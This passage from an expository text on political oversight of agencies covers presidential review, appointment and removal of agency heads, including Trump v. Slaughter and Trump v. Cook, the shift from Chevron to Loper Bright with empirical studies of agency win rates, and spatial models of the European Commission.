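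The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) does change agency rules. In *Rulemaking* (2003), the Government Accountability Office examined 85 drafts from health, safety and environmental agencies that had changed during OIRA's review, that OIRA had returned, or that the agency had withdrawn. It concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. The sample excluded rules that passed review unchanged, so the share for all rules would be lower.

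Delay can matter as much as changes to the text. Curtis Copeland's *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Agency officials told Copeland that some White House staff had not wanted costly or controversial rules issued before the 2012 election. Barack Obama had appointed the heads of the agencies concerned, so a long review does not by itself show that an agency's aims differ from the president's.

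In February 2025 Donald Trump extended review to many independent agencies. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), they must now send major regulatory actions to the office before adopting them. Until June 2026, a commissioner who refused could argue that this was not a lawful ground for dismissal. Since a Supreme Court ruling that month, the president can remove her without cause.

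### Choosing agency heads

The Senate must confirm most agency heads, and its bargaining power depends on who runs the agency if it withholds consent. Suppose the current head, at 35, stays until the Senate confirms a successor. The Senate, at 50, prefers anyone between 35 and 65 to the current head, so the president can get a nominee at just under 65 confirmed. If an acting head at 70 runs the agency instead, the Senate would prefer a nominee at 60, but the president has no reason to nominate one.

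The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits the president's use of acting officials. An acting official can generally serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. The president must usually choose the agency's first deputy, someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior official from the same agency. An acting head may run out of time to complete a major rule, but can stop work on one almost at once. The Act does not cover members of multi-member commissions, so their seats stay empty until the Senate confirms someone.

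Presidents can also add political appointees below the agency head. This makes an agency more responsive to the president, but it may harm the agency's work. The gain in responsiveness fits Wood and Waterman's finding that appointments were the most influential tool. On performance, David Lewis's *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) compared the grades that George W. Bush's budget office gave to hundreds of federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees received systematically lower grades than those run by career managers. The appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but they had less experience in the bureau and left sooner.

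Presidents choose which programmes to put under appointees, and they may favour those in agencies that already perform badly. If so, Lewis's comparison exaggerates the damage appointees do. He adjusted for differences between programmes, but no adjustment can fully rule this out. Biased grading is less of a concern, because Bush's budget office graded the programmes and had little reason to mark down his appointees.

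### Replacing the head

Removal lets the president act before a term ends. He can replace the agency head, whose position is 35, with someone who shares his aims, and policy moves to 70 without a new law. The House and Senate both want a lower policy, but he will veto a bill to lower it.

| Lever the president uses | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Review of draft rules | 45 |
| Nomination, with the old head serving until the Senate consents | Just under 65 |
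| Removal, with an acting head at 70 | 70 |

The disagreement that protected the first head from Congress now protects her replacement, so the president now has the discretion that division had given the agency. If all three overseers preferred policy at 50, the president would gain little from the power to dismiss the head, because he and Congress could agree on a law to move policy there anyway. Removal power is therefore most valuable to a president whose views are far from those of Congress, unless his views are so extreme that two-thirds of each chamber will override his veto.

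A president may be able to change an agency's policy without firing anyone. Suppose he wants policy at 70 but, because a dismissal would embarrass him, would fire the agency head only if policy were more than 15 points away. A head who prefers 35 but wants to keep her job will set policy at 55. There would be no firing or order on record, and she would seem to have moderate views.

### The law of removal up to 2021

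The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but the only way it mentions of removing them is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that Woodrow Wilson could dismiss a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law had required. Much of the Court's reasoning applied to executive officers in general.

Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, two years into a seven-year term. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such cause. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously for the executor. They reasoned that the commission was not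 purely executive, because it filled in the details of laws as a legislature does and decided cases as a court does.

Congress relied on this ruling when it designed many agencies. Within weeks, the House added the same kind of protection from removal to its bill creating the National Labor Relations Board. An agency head with this protection could choose any policy in the gridlock interval without fear of being dismissed for it. In our example, she could keep policy at 35 for the rest of her term.

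The Court later refused to extend the exception. *Seila Law* (2020) struck down the removal protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sole director, and *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the sole director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Commissions with several members kept their protection, and the main opinion in *Seila Law* suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau's structure by turning it into a commission.

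### Trump v. Slaughter

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair on his first day in office, as the statute allowed, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March, while the Senate was still considering his nominee for her seat, he fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

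A president can change a commission's policy by firing members, even before anyone replaces them. Suppose the five members had been at 30, 35, 40, 65 and 70, with policy at 40. After the member at 30 resigns, the remaining four split evenly on whether to raise policy, so it stays at 40. If the president then fires the members at 35 and 40, the remaining two can raise policy to at least 65 without the Senate having voted on any replacement. A statutory limit of three commissioners from one party does not prevent this, because it does not require the president to fill the empty seats.

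Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it, took the case early and decided it on 29 June 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held, by six votes to three, that the commission's removal protection was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began from the constitutional text that gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president needs subordinates because nobody could carry out all the laws alone, and in Roberts's view they can be answerable to him only if he can dismiss them. Roberts relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress, which he read as settling that the Constitution gave the president the removal power. He considered the commission executive because, under some 80 statutes, it makes rules with the force of law, investigates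 firms and decides cases against them, and sues on behalf of the United States.

The majority left several questions open, including whether judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from removal. Congress may still create bodies that only collect information for it. The ruling affects roughly two dozen other independent agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

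Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that *Humphrey's Executor* had decided the same question about the same statute. She read the 1789 debate as settling only that presidents could dismiss officials when Congress had said nothing about removal, and argued that the Constitution left the rest to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions, and none had vetoed a bill because it created one.

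Agencies' independence never depended only on removal protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurring opinion at the Supreme Court that the statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no removal protection, yet presidents had generally treated both as independent, giving up control that the law allowed them. Commissions with full removal protection still responded to elections. Sotomayor pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission's priorities had shifted under each of the last four presidents, who chose its chair and influenced its budget.

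### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court left Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Fed's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, whom a president can remove only "for cause" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). If every governor served a full term, one seat would open every two years, so a president would fill two seats in a four-year term, short of a majority.

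Trump announced in August 2025 that he was removing Cook, alleging that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the board. She denies this and argues that he wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates. In this case the president claimed cause, so the dispute was about what the statute required of him.

Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in Slaughter's case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, they held that the protection was constitutional and that a governor must receive notice and a hearing before removal. Trump's social media post did not count as either. However, Courthouse News Service's *Supreme Court sinks Trump’s attempt to take over Fed board* reports Roberts's view that a governor is not entitled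 to a full trial or to meet the president. The majority did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would be sufficient cause for removal.

The Court distinguished the Fed from other agencies by its history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in the country's early decades, influenced monetary policy outside the president's full control. The economic case for independent central bankers, described earlier, also supports the exception. Sotomayor agreed that the Fed should be independent but could not see why the same reasoning applied only to the Fed. The Fed also enforces laws against private firms, with penalties of up to a million dollars a day, the kind of power that made the Federal Trade Commission executive.

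Cook's protection from removal may be mainly procedural. On 7 October 2026 Trump set up a three-member committee to decide whether there was cause to remove her (The Straits Times, *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*). He called for a hearing in early November, which the White House later moved to 14 December (Ballard Spahr, *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook*, 2026). In November her lawyer said she would not take part, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). If the president can appoint the panel that finds cause, the strength of her protection depends largely on how closely judges examine the panel's findings.

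The Fed also shows how little control a single appointment may bring. Trump chose Kevin Warsh as its chairman in 2026, and in September the Fed's policy committee raised interest rates under Warsh. Cook voted with the majority.

### What agencies and Congress have done since

Much of the change in the agencies came before the ruling, because the president acted as though he already had the power. He had fired Democratic members of several other commissions, including those that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). When the justices ruled, the Federal Trade Commission still had only two of its five seats filled.

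The ruling made it risky for the remaining commissioners to resist. They must submit major rules for White House review. The National Law Review points out that a president can also influence their staff by directing an agency's head to act and dismissing her if she refuses. Commissioners may also work for the president outside their agencies. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, sits on the committee investigating Cook. Most compliance of this kind leaves no trace, so counting firings since June would understate the effect.

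Members of Congress appear to have responded only with statements. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, said the decision "takes a wrecking ball to a 90-year pillar of American law" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026). Republicans held both chambers, and many conservatives had wanted this result for years.

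A hostile Congress would also find it hard to respond. Gorsuch asked whether lawmakers would have delegated so much power to commissions had they known that presidents would come to control them, and he described the difficulty of taking it back as a ratchet. Congress delegated the power by ordinary majorities with a president's signature. Taking it back requires either another president's signature, which few presidents will give because it reduces their own authority, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

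The ruling therefore surprised lawmakers in a way that models of delegation usually exclude. In the earlier example of a ceiling on an expert, Congress set a lower ceiling if it expected the president to replace a moderate head. But the Congress that created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 could not have anticipated the ruling when it told the agency to stop "unfair methods of competition" without defining them.

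Congress's main remaining tool is its control over funding, but, as in the earlier example, threatening to withhold an agency's funds helps only a chamber that wants less regulation than the president does. In new laws, Congress could put an expiry date on each grant of authority, so that the power would lapse unless both chambers voted to renew it. The president would have to sign such a law, but he might do so if he needed the authority.

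### Career policy staff

Most federal employees below the political appointees can be dismissed only for poor performance or misconduct, after notice, and can appeal. The law exempts posts of a "confidential policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from these protections. Administrations long applied this exemption to political appointees. In October 2020 Trump ordered a new category, Schedule F, which would have extended the exemption to career staff who work on policy. Joe Biden revoked the order within days of taking office, and Trump revived the plan in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career.

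The government issued a final rule for the new category in early 2026. According to Gorsuch, the rule exposes "tens of thousands" of additional posts in executive and independent agencies to the exemption. Officials in these posts keep their jobs by default when a new president takes office, but they lose the ordinary procedures for contesting a dismissal.

The Supreme Court did not rule on the rest of the civil service. Its older cases allow Congress to protect lower-ranking officers from removal, and the majority neither questioned nor reaffirmed them. This worried Sotomayor because Roberts's chain of command runs from the president down to the lowest officers, and the government's lawyer had not denied that its argument might extend to career staff. Employees who keep their protection also depend on the Merit Systems Protection Board to hear their appeals, and she listed that board among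 the agencies whose members the president may now be able to remove at will.

Less security could discourage officials from learning their jobs well. In the earlier example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, an official needed at least an 84 per cent chance of keeping his job to make learning worthwhile. If reclassification cut that chance to 50 per cent, he would not make the effort. However, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found somewhat lower cost overruns when procurement officers belonged to the president's party. A president who could replace more career staff with allies might get more effort from them, but he would lose the experience that Lewis found in career managers. Neither study measured a change as large as the one the rule permits.

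### Accountability, expertise and old bargains

One of the dissenters, Elena Kagan, had made the best-known modern case for presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001), when she was a law professor who had worked in Clinton's White House. She argued that a president who openly directs agencies makes them easier for the public to understand and more responsive to it. In her view, the president has a national electorate and can coordinate agencies that would otherwise pursue conflicting aims. She therefore wanted courts to presume that when a statute gives power to an ordinary executive official, the president may direct its use. But she accepted that Congress could insulate an agency from that control, which is consistent with her vote in 2026.

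Roberts turned the democratic argument into a constitutional requirement. When one person is in charge, voters know whom to credit or blame, whereas a commissioner with a seven-year term can make an unpopular decision without answering to anyone they elected. This is a serious objection to agency discretion, since an official at 35 may hold a policy that neither the Senate nor the president wants. But elections are an imprecise remedy, because a voter has one vote with which to judge a president's handling of the economy, foreign policy and the 80 statutes that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

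The majority also denied that independent agencies had been independent. It quoted Kagan's own observation that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. Weingast and Moran's study of the same commission offers some support, since it found that the commission's cases followed the views of a Senate subcommittee. If they were right, part of the control that the president gained in 2026 came from congressional committees, and the agency had less discretion to lose than the width of the gridlock interval suggests.

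The dissent treated accountability to the president as one value among several. Long, staggered terms let commissioners learn their subject and kept policy from changing abruptly at each election. Having members from both parties made it harder to use an agency against political opponents. Gorsuch doubted that neutral experts had ever run these bodies, and William Humphrey's case supports him. Humphrey was a former congressman who owed his seat largely to party loyalty and had close ties to a timber industry that the commission had investigated. His case shows that a protected official can still be partisan, but removing the protection does not make his successors any more expert, and it gives them a reason to tell the president what he wants to hear.

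Gorsuch saw a further danger in combining the agencies under one person's direction. A firm that has displeased the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but it would find it harder to survive if it also faced a new trade rule against its business and a prosecution under securities regulations. Separate commissions with their own aims could not easily have coordinated such a campaign.

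The dissent's argument about lawmakers' bargains is closest to the theory of drift. Sotomayor quoted Robert Cushman's 1941 history of the commissions, according to which nobody had proposed creating the Federal Trade Commission unless it was to be independent. On this account, removal protection was one of the conditions on which Congress delegated power, and the Court has ended the protection while leaving the delegation in force. Gorsuch conceded much of this but noted that Congress had also given sweeping powers to agencies whose heads presidents could always dismiss, so some of the delegation would probably have happened anyway.

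Whether presidential control increases drift depends on the president's position. In the example, the agency's head at 35 was 10 points from the original bargain of 45, and her replacement at 70 is 25 points from it. But if the president and the Senate swapped positions, putting him at 50 and the Senate at 70, the gridlock interval would still run from 30 to 70. A head who wanted 65 could then hold policy 20 points from the bargain, and the president would bring it back to within 5 points by dismissing her.

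## Courts as overseers: what changes in legal doctrine reveal

A president who has appointed an agency's head must still work within the agency's statutes, and judges decide what those statutes mean. Three Supreme Court rulings since 1983 have changed how Congress and the courts can correct agencies, and researchers have used the last two to measure how much judicial deference matters.

### A court in the spatial model

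In the earlier example, the House prefers 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70. When only a new law can stop it, an agency that prefers 85 can raise policy from the original bargain of 45 to 70. Now suppose a court reviews the agency's policy before Congress responds and can bind the agency by ruling on what the statute means.

A court that enforces the bargain will rule that the statute means 45. The Senate and the president would like a higher policy, but the House will block any bill to raise it, so the agency loses all 25 points of drift. In practice judges cannot locate the bargain exactly, so the agency may keep a few points of drift. A court that defers to the agency leaves policy at 70. A court that wants 35 itself can rule that the statute means 35, and the House will block any bill to overturn that ruling too.

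The court's freedom has the same limits as the agency's. If the court preferred a policy of 20, it would do better to choose 30, because all three overseers would agree to pass a law raising any policy below 30.

| Court | Final policy with overseers at 30, 50 and 70 | Final policy with all overseers at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces the bargain of 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Defers to the agency | 70 | 50 |
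| Wants 35 | 35 | 50 |
| Wants 20 | 30 | 50 |

Overseers who agree can legislate their own policy whatever the court does, so the court's approach decides the outcome only when they are divided. Judges can then use the discretion that the division would otherwise have given the agency.

Economists and political scientists began to model courts in this way around 1990. Early examples are *A Rational Choice Theory of Supreme Court Statutory Decisions* (Gely and Spiller, 1990) and *A positive theory of statutory interpretation* (Ferejohn and Weingast, 1992). According to a survey by Spiller and Gely, this approach assumes that judges understand the legislative process and know what Congress wants. One of its first results was that Congress tends to let judges' decisions stand, because judges who can foresee a reversal will avoid it. The rarity of laws overturning court rulings therefore does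 not show that judges are free of Congress's influence. Weingast and Moran made the same point about agencies that receive little visible oversight.

To enforce the bargain, judges must also discover what it was. *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, by Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo, quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's objection that legislatures have many members and therefore "do not have 'intents' or 'designs'". If Easterbrook is right, a judge who claims to enforce 45 may just be choosing a number. McNollgast's *Legislative Intent* looks for evidence of intent in how Congress organises its work.

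### The end of the legislative veto

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a foreign student who had overstayed his visa. The attorney general suspended his deportation, but the House, acting alone, used a legislative veto to cancel the suspension. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

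Suppose the agency wants to raise policy from 45. Under a statute that let either chamber cancel a new rule, the House would have cancelled any increase. Under one that required both chambers to agree, the agency could have gone to 55, which the Senate likes as much as 45. After *Chadha*, it could go to 70, because a bill correcting it would need the president's signature. But if the president were at 50, he would sign a bill correcting anything higher, so the agency could go only to 50. The ruling therefore helped agencies most when the president agreed with them.

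Congress has since made some corrections easier to pass. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a simple majority of the Senate vote down a recent rule without a filibuster, but the president can veto the resolution. Lawmakers can also write statutes that leave agencies less discretion, and the state Medicaid laws suggest they do this when they oppose the governor and have no legislative veto.

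### Chevron and the benefit of the doubt

A year after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court decided *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, a term that could mean a single chimney or a whole factory. In 1981 the EPA chose the whole factory, so a firm could add equipment that polluted if it cut emissions elsewhere on the same site.

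The Court upheld the agency's choice with a two-step test, which Craig (2025) describes in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen themselves. In Craig's example, a judge who thought the wording could mean anything from 20 to 80 would accept the agency's reading of 70.

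According to *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018), the Court partly meant to reduce the influence of judges' politics by leaving policy choices in ambiguous laws to agencies. Earlier studies had found that judges' politics still mattered. The test allowed this, because a judge who disliked the agency's reading could find the statute clear at the first step.

### Did agencies win more often?

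Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott looked for an effect of *Chevron* in a 1990 article, using about 2,500 appeals court decisions from before and after the ruling. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) reports their figures. Courts affirmed agencies in 55 per cent of cases in 1965, 61 per cent in 1975, 76 per cent in 1984, 81 per cent in 1985 and 76 per cent in 1988. Much of the rise had therefore come by 1984, the year of the ruling, and by 1988 the rate was back at its 1984 level.

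Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied 1,558 agency interpretations from 2003 to 2013, all in appeals court decisions that cited *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 per cent of the interpretations and applied deference in 77 per cent. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the courts applied deference than when they did not. Barnett and Walker concluded that *Chevron* seemed to matter in the appeals courts, though perhaps not in the Supreme Court.

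This gap could exist even if the doctrine never changed a decision, because judges have some choice over which test to apply. Suppose judges would uphold 71 of every 100 interpretations whichever test they used. They apply *Chevron* in 59 of those 71 cases, where it supports the result, but in only 18 of the 29 cases that the agency loses. Agencies then win 77 per cent of cases with deference (59 of 77) and 52 per cent without it (12 of 23), again a gap of nearly 25 points. Stiglitz cites evidence that political considerations affect judges' choice of test. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018) studied that question directly in *The Politics of Selecting Chevron Deference*.

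Stiglitz avoided the problem by selecting cases without regard to what they cited. He started with about 490,000 published decisions of the appeals courts and the Supreme Court since 1875. He used language models to find the roughly 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute and to classify whether the agency had won. The models' classifications matched law students' judgments about 84 per cent of the time. Agencies won about 60 per cent of their appeals court cases in each of three periods: before 1937, when the law offered them little formal deference, from 1937 until *Chevron*, and under *Chevron*.

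He then compared decisions made before and after 1984, using windows of 5 to 40 years on each side. Some versions compared each judge's later decisions only with that same judge's earlier ones. Almost none of the estimated changes in the appeals courts were distinguishable from zero, and all but one were reliably smaller than 5 percentage points. With a five-year window and adjustments for judge and agency, the estimated rise was 0.4 points.

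Random errors in classifying wins and losses make a real change look smaller. If the models classify both wins and losses correctly 84 per cent of the time, a true rise of 5 points would appear as about 3.4. Such errors could hide a modest effect of *Chevron*, but hardly one as large as 25 points.

### How agencies and litigants adapt

Agencies that expect deference may take more legal risks, so a stable win rate in court does not prove that deference doctrine is unimportant. In Stiglitz's model, an agency choosing how boldly to read a statute weighs a bolder policy against the greater chance of losing in court.

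Suppose the boldness of an agency's policy runs from 0 to 100 and judges' tolerance for boldness is spread evenly over the same range. The agency gets nothing if it loses in court, so it maximises boldness multiplied by its chance of winning. Without deference, its best choice is 50, which wins half the time. Deference that adds 20 points to every judge's tolerance would raise the win rate to 70 per cent if the agency stayed at 50. But the agency does better by moving to 60, where it wins 60 per cent of the time, so the win rate rises by only half as much as it would have if policy had stayed the same.

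The same arithmetic suggests that when deference ends, rules already written at 60 will win only 40 per cent of the time. Once agencies go back to writing rules at 50, they should again win 50 per cent of the time. The first court decisions after such a change therefore exaggerate its lasting effect on win rates.

Stiglitz doubts that adaptation explains his results. Win rates hardly moved even in the first years after *Chevron*, before agencies had much time to adjust, and some agencies did worse. He accepts that he cannot rule adaptation out, because nobody has a reliable measure of how bold an agency's reading of a statute is.

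Opponents of a rule adapt too, since they have less reason to sue when they expect to lose. Stiglitz considers this less of a problem than in private disputes, because an important regulation usually costs someone enough to justify a lawsuit. As a rough guide, he uses a former EPA administrator's statement that 80 per cent of the agency's rules ended up in court, though a study he discusses, by Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters, found a lower rate. Disputes that never reach court can still greatly affect the estimates. For the shift towards deference around 1937, Stiglitz calculated that if 25 per cent of disputes stayed out of court before it and 40 per cent after, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 11.

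### Loper Bright

In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case concerned a rule that made fishing companies pay for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He wrote that every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacted it, and that judges must find that meaning themselves.

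The Court left agencies some protection. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, as the Court had allowed in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). If the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice, judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Congress can therefore still delegate discretion to an agency by writing it into the law.

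Craig studied the first six months of lower court decisions. In direct challenges to new rules, courts upheld the rule in 6 decisions and blocked it or sent it back to the agency in 31. They fully upheld agency orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions, in 54 of 76 cases. Several decisions could concern the same rule, so the 37 rulings are not independent, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable under the old doctrine. Even before 2024, the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for regulations on especially important questions.

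Goodwin and Holm (2026) found 91 lower court cases that applied some part of the new approach in the first 14 months. They wrote *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under *Chevron* settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
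| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm contrast agencies' overall win rate of 57 per cent with rates above 70 per cent under *Chevron*. But the higher figures come from studies that selected cases differently. Stiglitz's average for the appeals courts over the past century is 58 per cent, and by that measure the new rate would be ordinary. *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies* (2025), a student thesis that compared 173 federal cases, even found that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5 per cent after the ruling. These samples are too small to establish whether the ruling changed how often agencies win.

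Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that their statutes are ambiguous, since agencies did so badly when courts found the wording clear. This advice may confuse cause and effect. A judge who has already concluded that an agency is wrong has a reason to call the statute clear. A better argument about ambiguity might only lead that judge to call the statute ambiguous and still rule against the agency.

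Cases that courts considered under both doctrines avoid some of these problems. Recasting Regulations, a newsletter, describes one in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's reading of an energy law as "reasonable" under *Chevron*. When the court had to decide again after *Loper Bright*, it upheld the same reading as the best one. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), an outline from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, describes a challenge to a Labor Department rule that had a different result. The department won in the trial court under *Chevron* and lost on appeal after *Loper Bright*. This case is weaker evidence than the first because the judges changed along with the doctrine.

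### Less room, or the same room for judges?

Defenders of *Loper Bright* believe courts are now enforcing Congress's bargains. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from another advocacy group, treats the lower win rate as evidence that judges are correcting agencies that had drifted beyond their statutes. One of Craig's cases fits this view. Congress let federal prisoners earn time credits towards early release by taking part in certain programmes. The Bureau of Prisons counted participation only after a prisoner reached his assigned prison, but a court in New Jersey held that eligibility began when he entered federal custody.

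Defenders also argue that deference let agencies change a law's meaning whenever the presidency changed hands. Justice Gorsuch complained of readings that moved "on the shift of political winds", a phrase quoted in Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested this claim on two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron*, and found that agencies seldom reversed their positions. This finding weakens the defenders' claim, but the study does not cover rules that agencies changed before a court had upheld them.

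Critics reply that judges disagree about the best reading of a statute and that the new approach gives them too little guidance. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* concludes that courts have followed no consistent framework. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that, a year after the ruling, appeals courts also disagreed about how much weight to give an agency's view.

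Courts can reason differently and still reach the same result. Craig describes three trial courts that had to decide whether mobile phone users could count as "residential" subscribers, whom the law protects from unwanted sales calls. One interpreted the statute for itself, one found that Congress had given the communications regulator discretion, and one found the regulator's view persuasive. All three accepted that mobile users could qualify.

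Because judges have little time and no technical staff, Stiglitz expects them to keep siding with agencies in most cases and to rule against agencies only in the few they care about most. Craig's early figures show a similar pattern, in which courts uphold routine orders and reject new rules. If this continues, agencies will keep most of their discretion over everyday decisions and lose it mainly over new and controversial policies.

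The authority to settle unclear wording has moved from agencies to judges. Win rates do not show how judges use it, because two very different rulings can each count as one loss for the agency. A ruling that returns policy from 70 to the bargain of 45 removes the drift. A ruling that moves policy to a judge's own preference of 35 leaves it 10 points from the bargain on the other side. Either ruling will stand as long as the House, Senate and president remain at 30, 50 and 70, and a new president cannot undo it by replacing the agency's head.

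## The European Commission under Council and Parliament

The European Commission drafts most laws of the European Union (EU) and carries out many of them. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead it. Its overseers are the Council, where national ministers vote on laws, the directly elected European Parliament, and the Court of Justice. Unlike an American agency, the Commission has no president who can replace its leaders at will and take over its discretionary decisions. National governments choose the commissioners but cannot dismiss them.

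| Step | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Pass or amend an ordinary law | The Commission to propose it, then a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament |
| Pass a law on taxation and some other sensitive subjects | The Commission to propose it, then every government |
| Revise the treaties | Every government, and ratification in every member state |
| Dismiss the whole Commission | Two-thirds of the votes cast in the Parliament, and a majority of its members |
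| Annul a Commission decision | The Court, but someone has to bring a case |

A qualified majority today means at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November*. The Commission also has some control over whether lawmakers correct it, because a corrective law normally starts with a Commission proposal. The Council and the Parliament can request a proposal, but under the treaties the Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

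### How hard it is to overrule the Commission

Scholars of European integration long disagreed about whether the Commission was a driving force behind integration or governments remained in charge. Pollack (1997), in *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community*, treated the question as a principal-agent problem. He concluded that the Commission's autonomy depends on how far the governments' aims differ from the Commission's and from one another's, the voting rule for overruling it, who has the relevant information, and whether the Commission has allies among firms and other groups inside the member states. He developed the argument at length in *The engines of European integration* (2003).

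Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), focused on the voting rule. Their example has seven governments, ordered from least to most favourable to integration. On the 100-point line, we can put them at 10, 20 and so on up to 70, with the Commission at 90 and an existing law that aimed at 40. As in the American models, the Commission moves first and can choose any policy in the gridlock interval without being overruled.

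| Consent needed to overrule the Commission | Policies no new law can replace | Policy the Commission can hold |
|---|---|---|
| All seven governments | 10–70 | 70 |
| Five of the seven | 30–50 | 50 |
| Four of the seven | 40 only | 40 |
| Five of the seven, and a Parliament at 65 | 30–65 | 65 |

When Tsebelis and Garrett wrote, a qualified majority needed roughly five out of seven votes. Under that rule, the government at 50 is decisive, because the four governments below it need its vote to lower policy. If the Parliament must also consent, it can protect any policy up to its ideal point.

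Tsebelis and Garrett used the model to explain the Commission's history. The founding treaty provided for majority voting from 1966, but in practice governments kept national vetoes for another twenty years. The Commission had wide discretion in that period because only unanimous governments could correct it, but the vetoes also meant that the Council passed few laws for it to carry out. With majority voting in the late 1980s, the Council passed many more laws and could more easily correct how the Commission carried them out. The treaties of the 1990s gave the Parliament an equal say over much legislation, so Tsebelis and Garrett expected the Commission's discretion to grow again.

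They considered the objection that governments would foresee this and write tighter laws. They replied that governments must also agree on the restrictions, which is harder under unanimity, and that whether they manage to do so is an empirical question. The model also assumes that the Council can easily monitor the Commission. Pollack's emphasis on information is a useful correction, because a government that does not know what the Commission has done cannot start to assemble a majority against it.

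The prediction also requires the Commission to have aims of its own, and there is some evidence that it does. In a review of *The Powers of the Union*, Häge (2008) reports that the Commission favours integration more than the Council does, even if each commissioner is assumed to be a perfect agent of his or her national party.

### Independence on purpose

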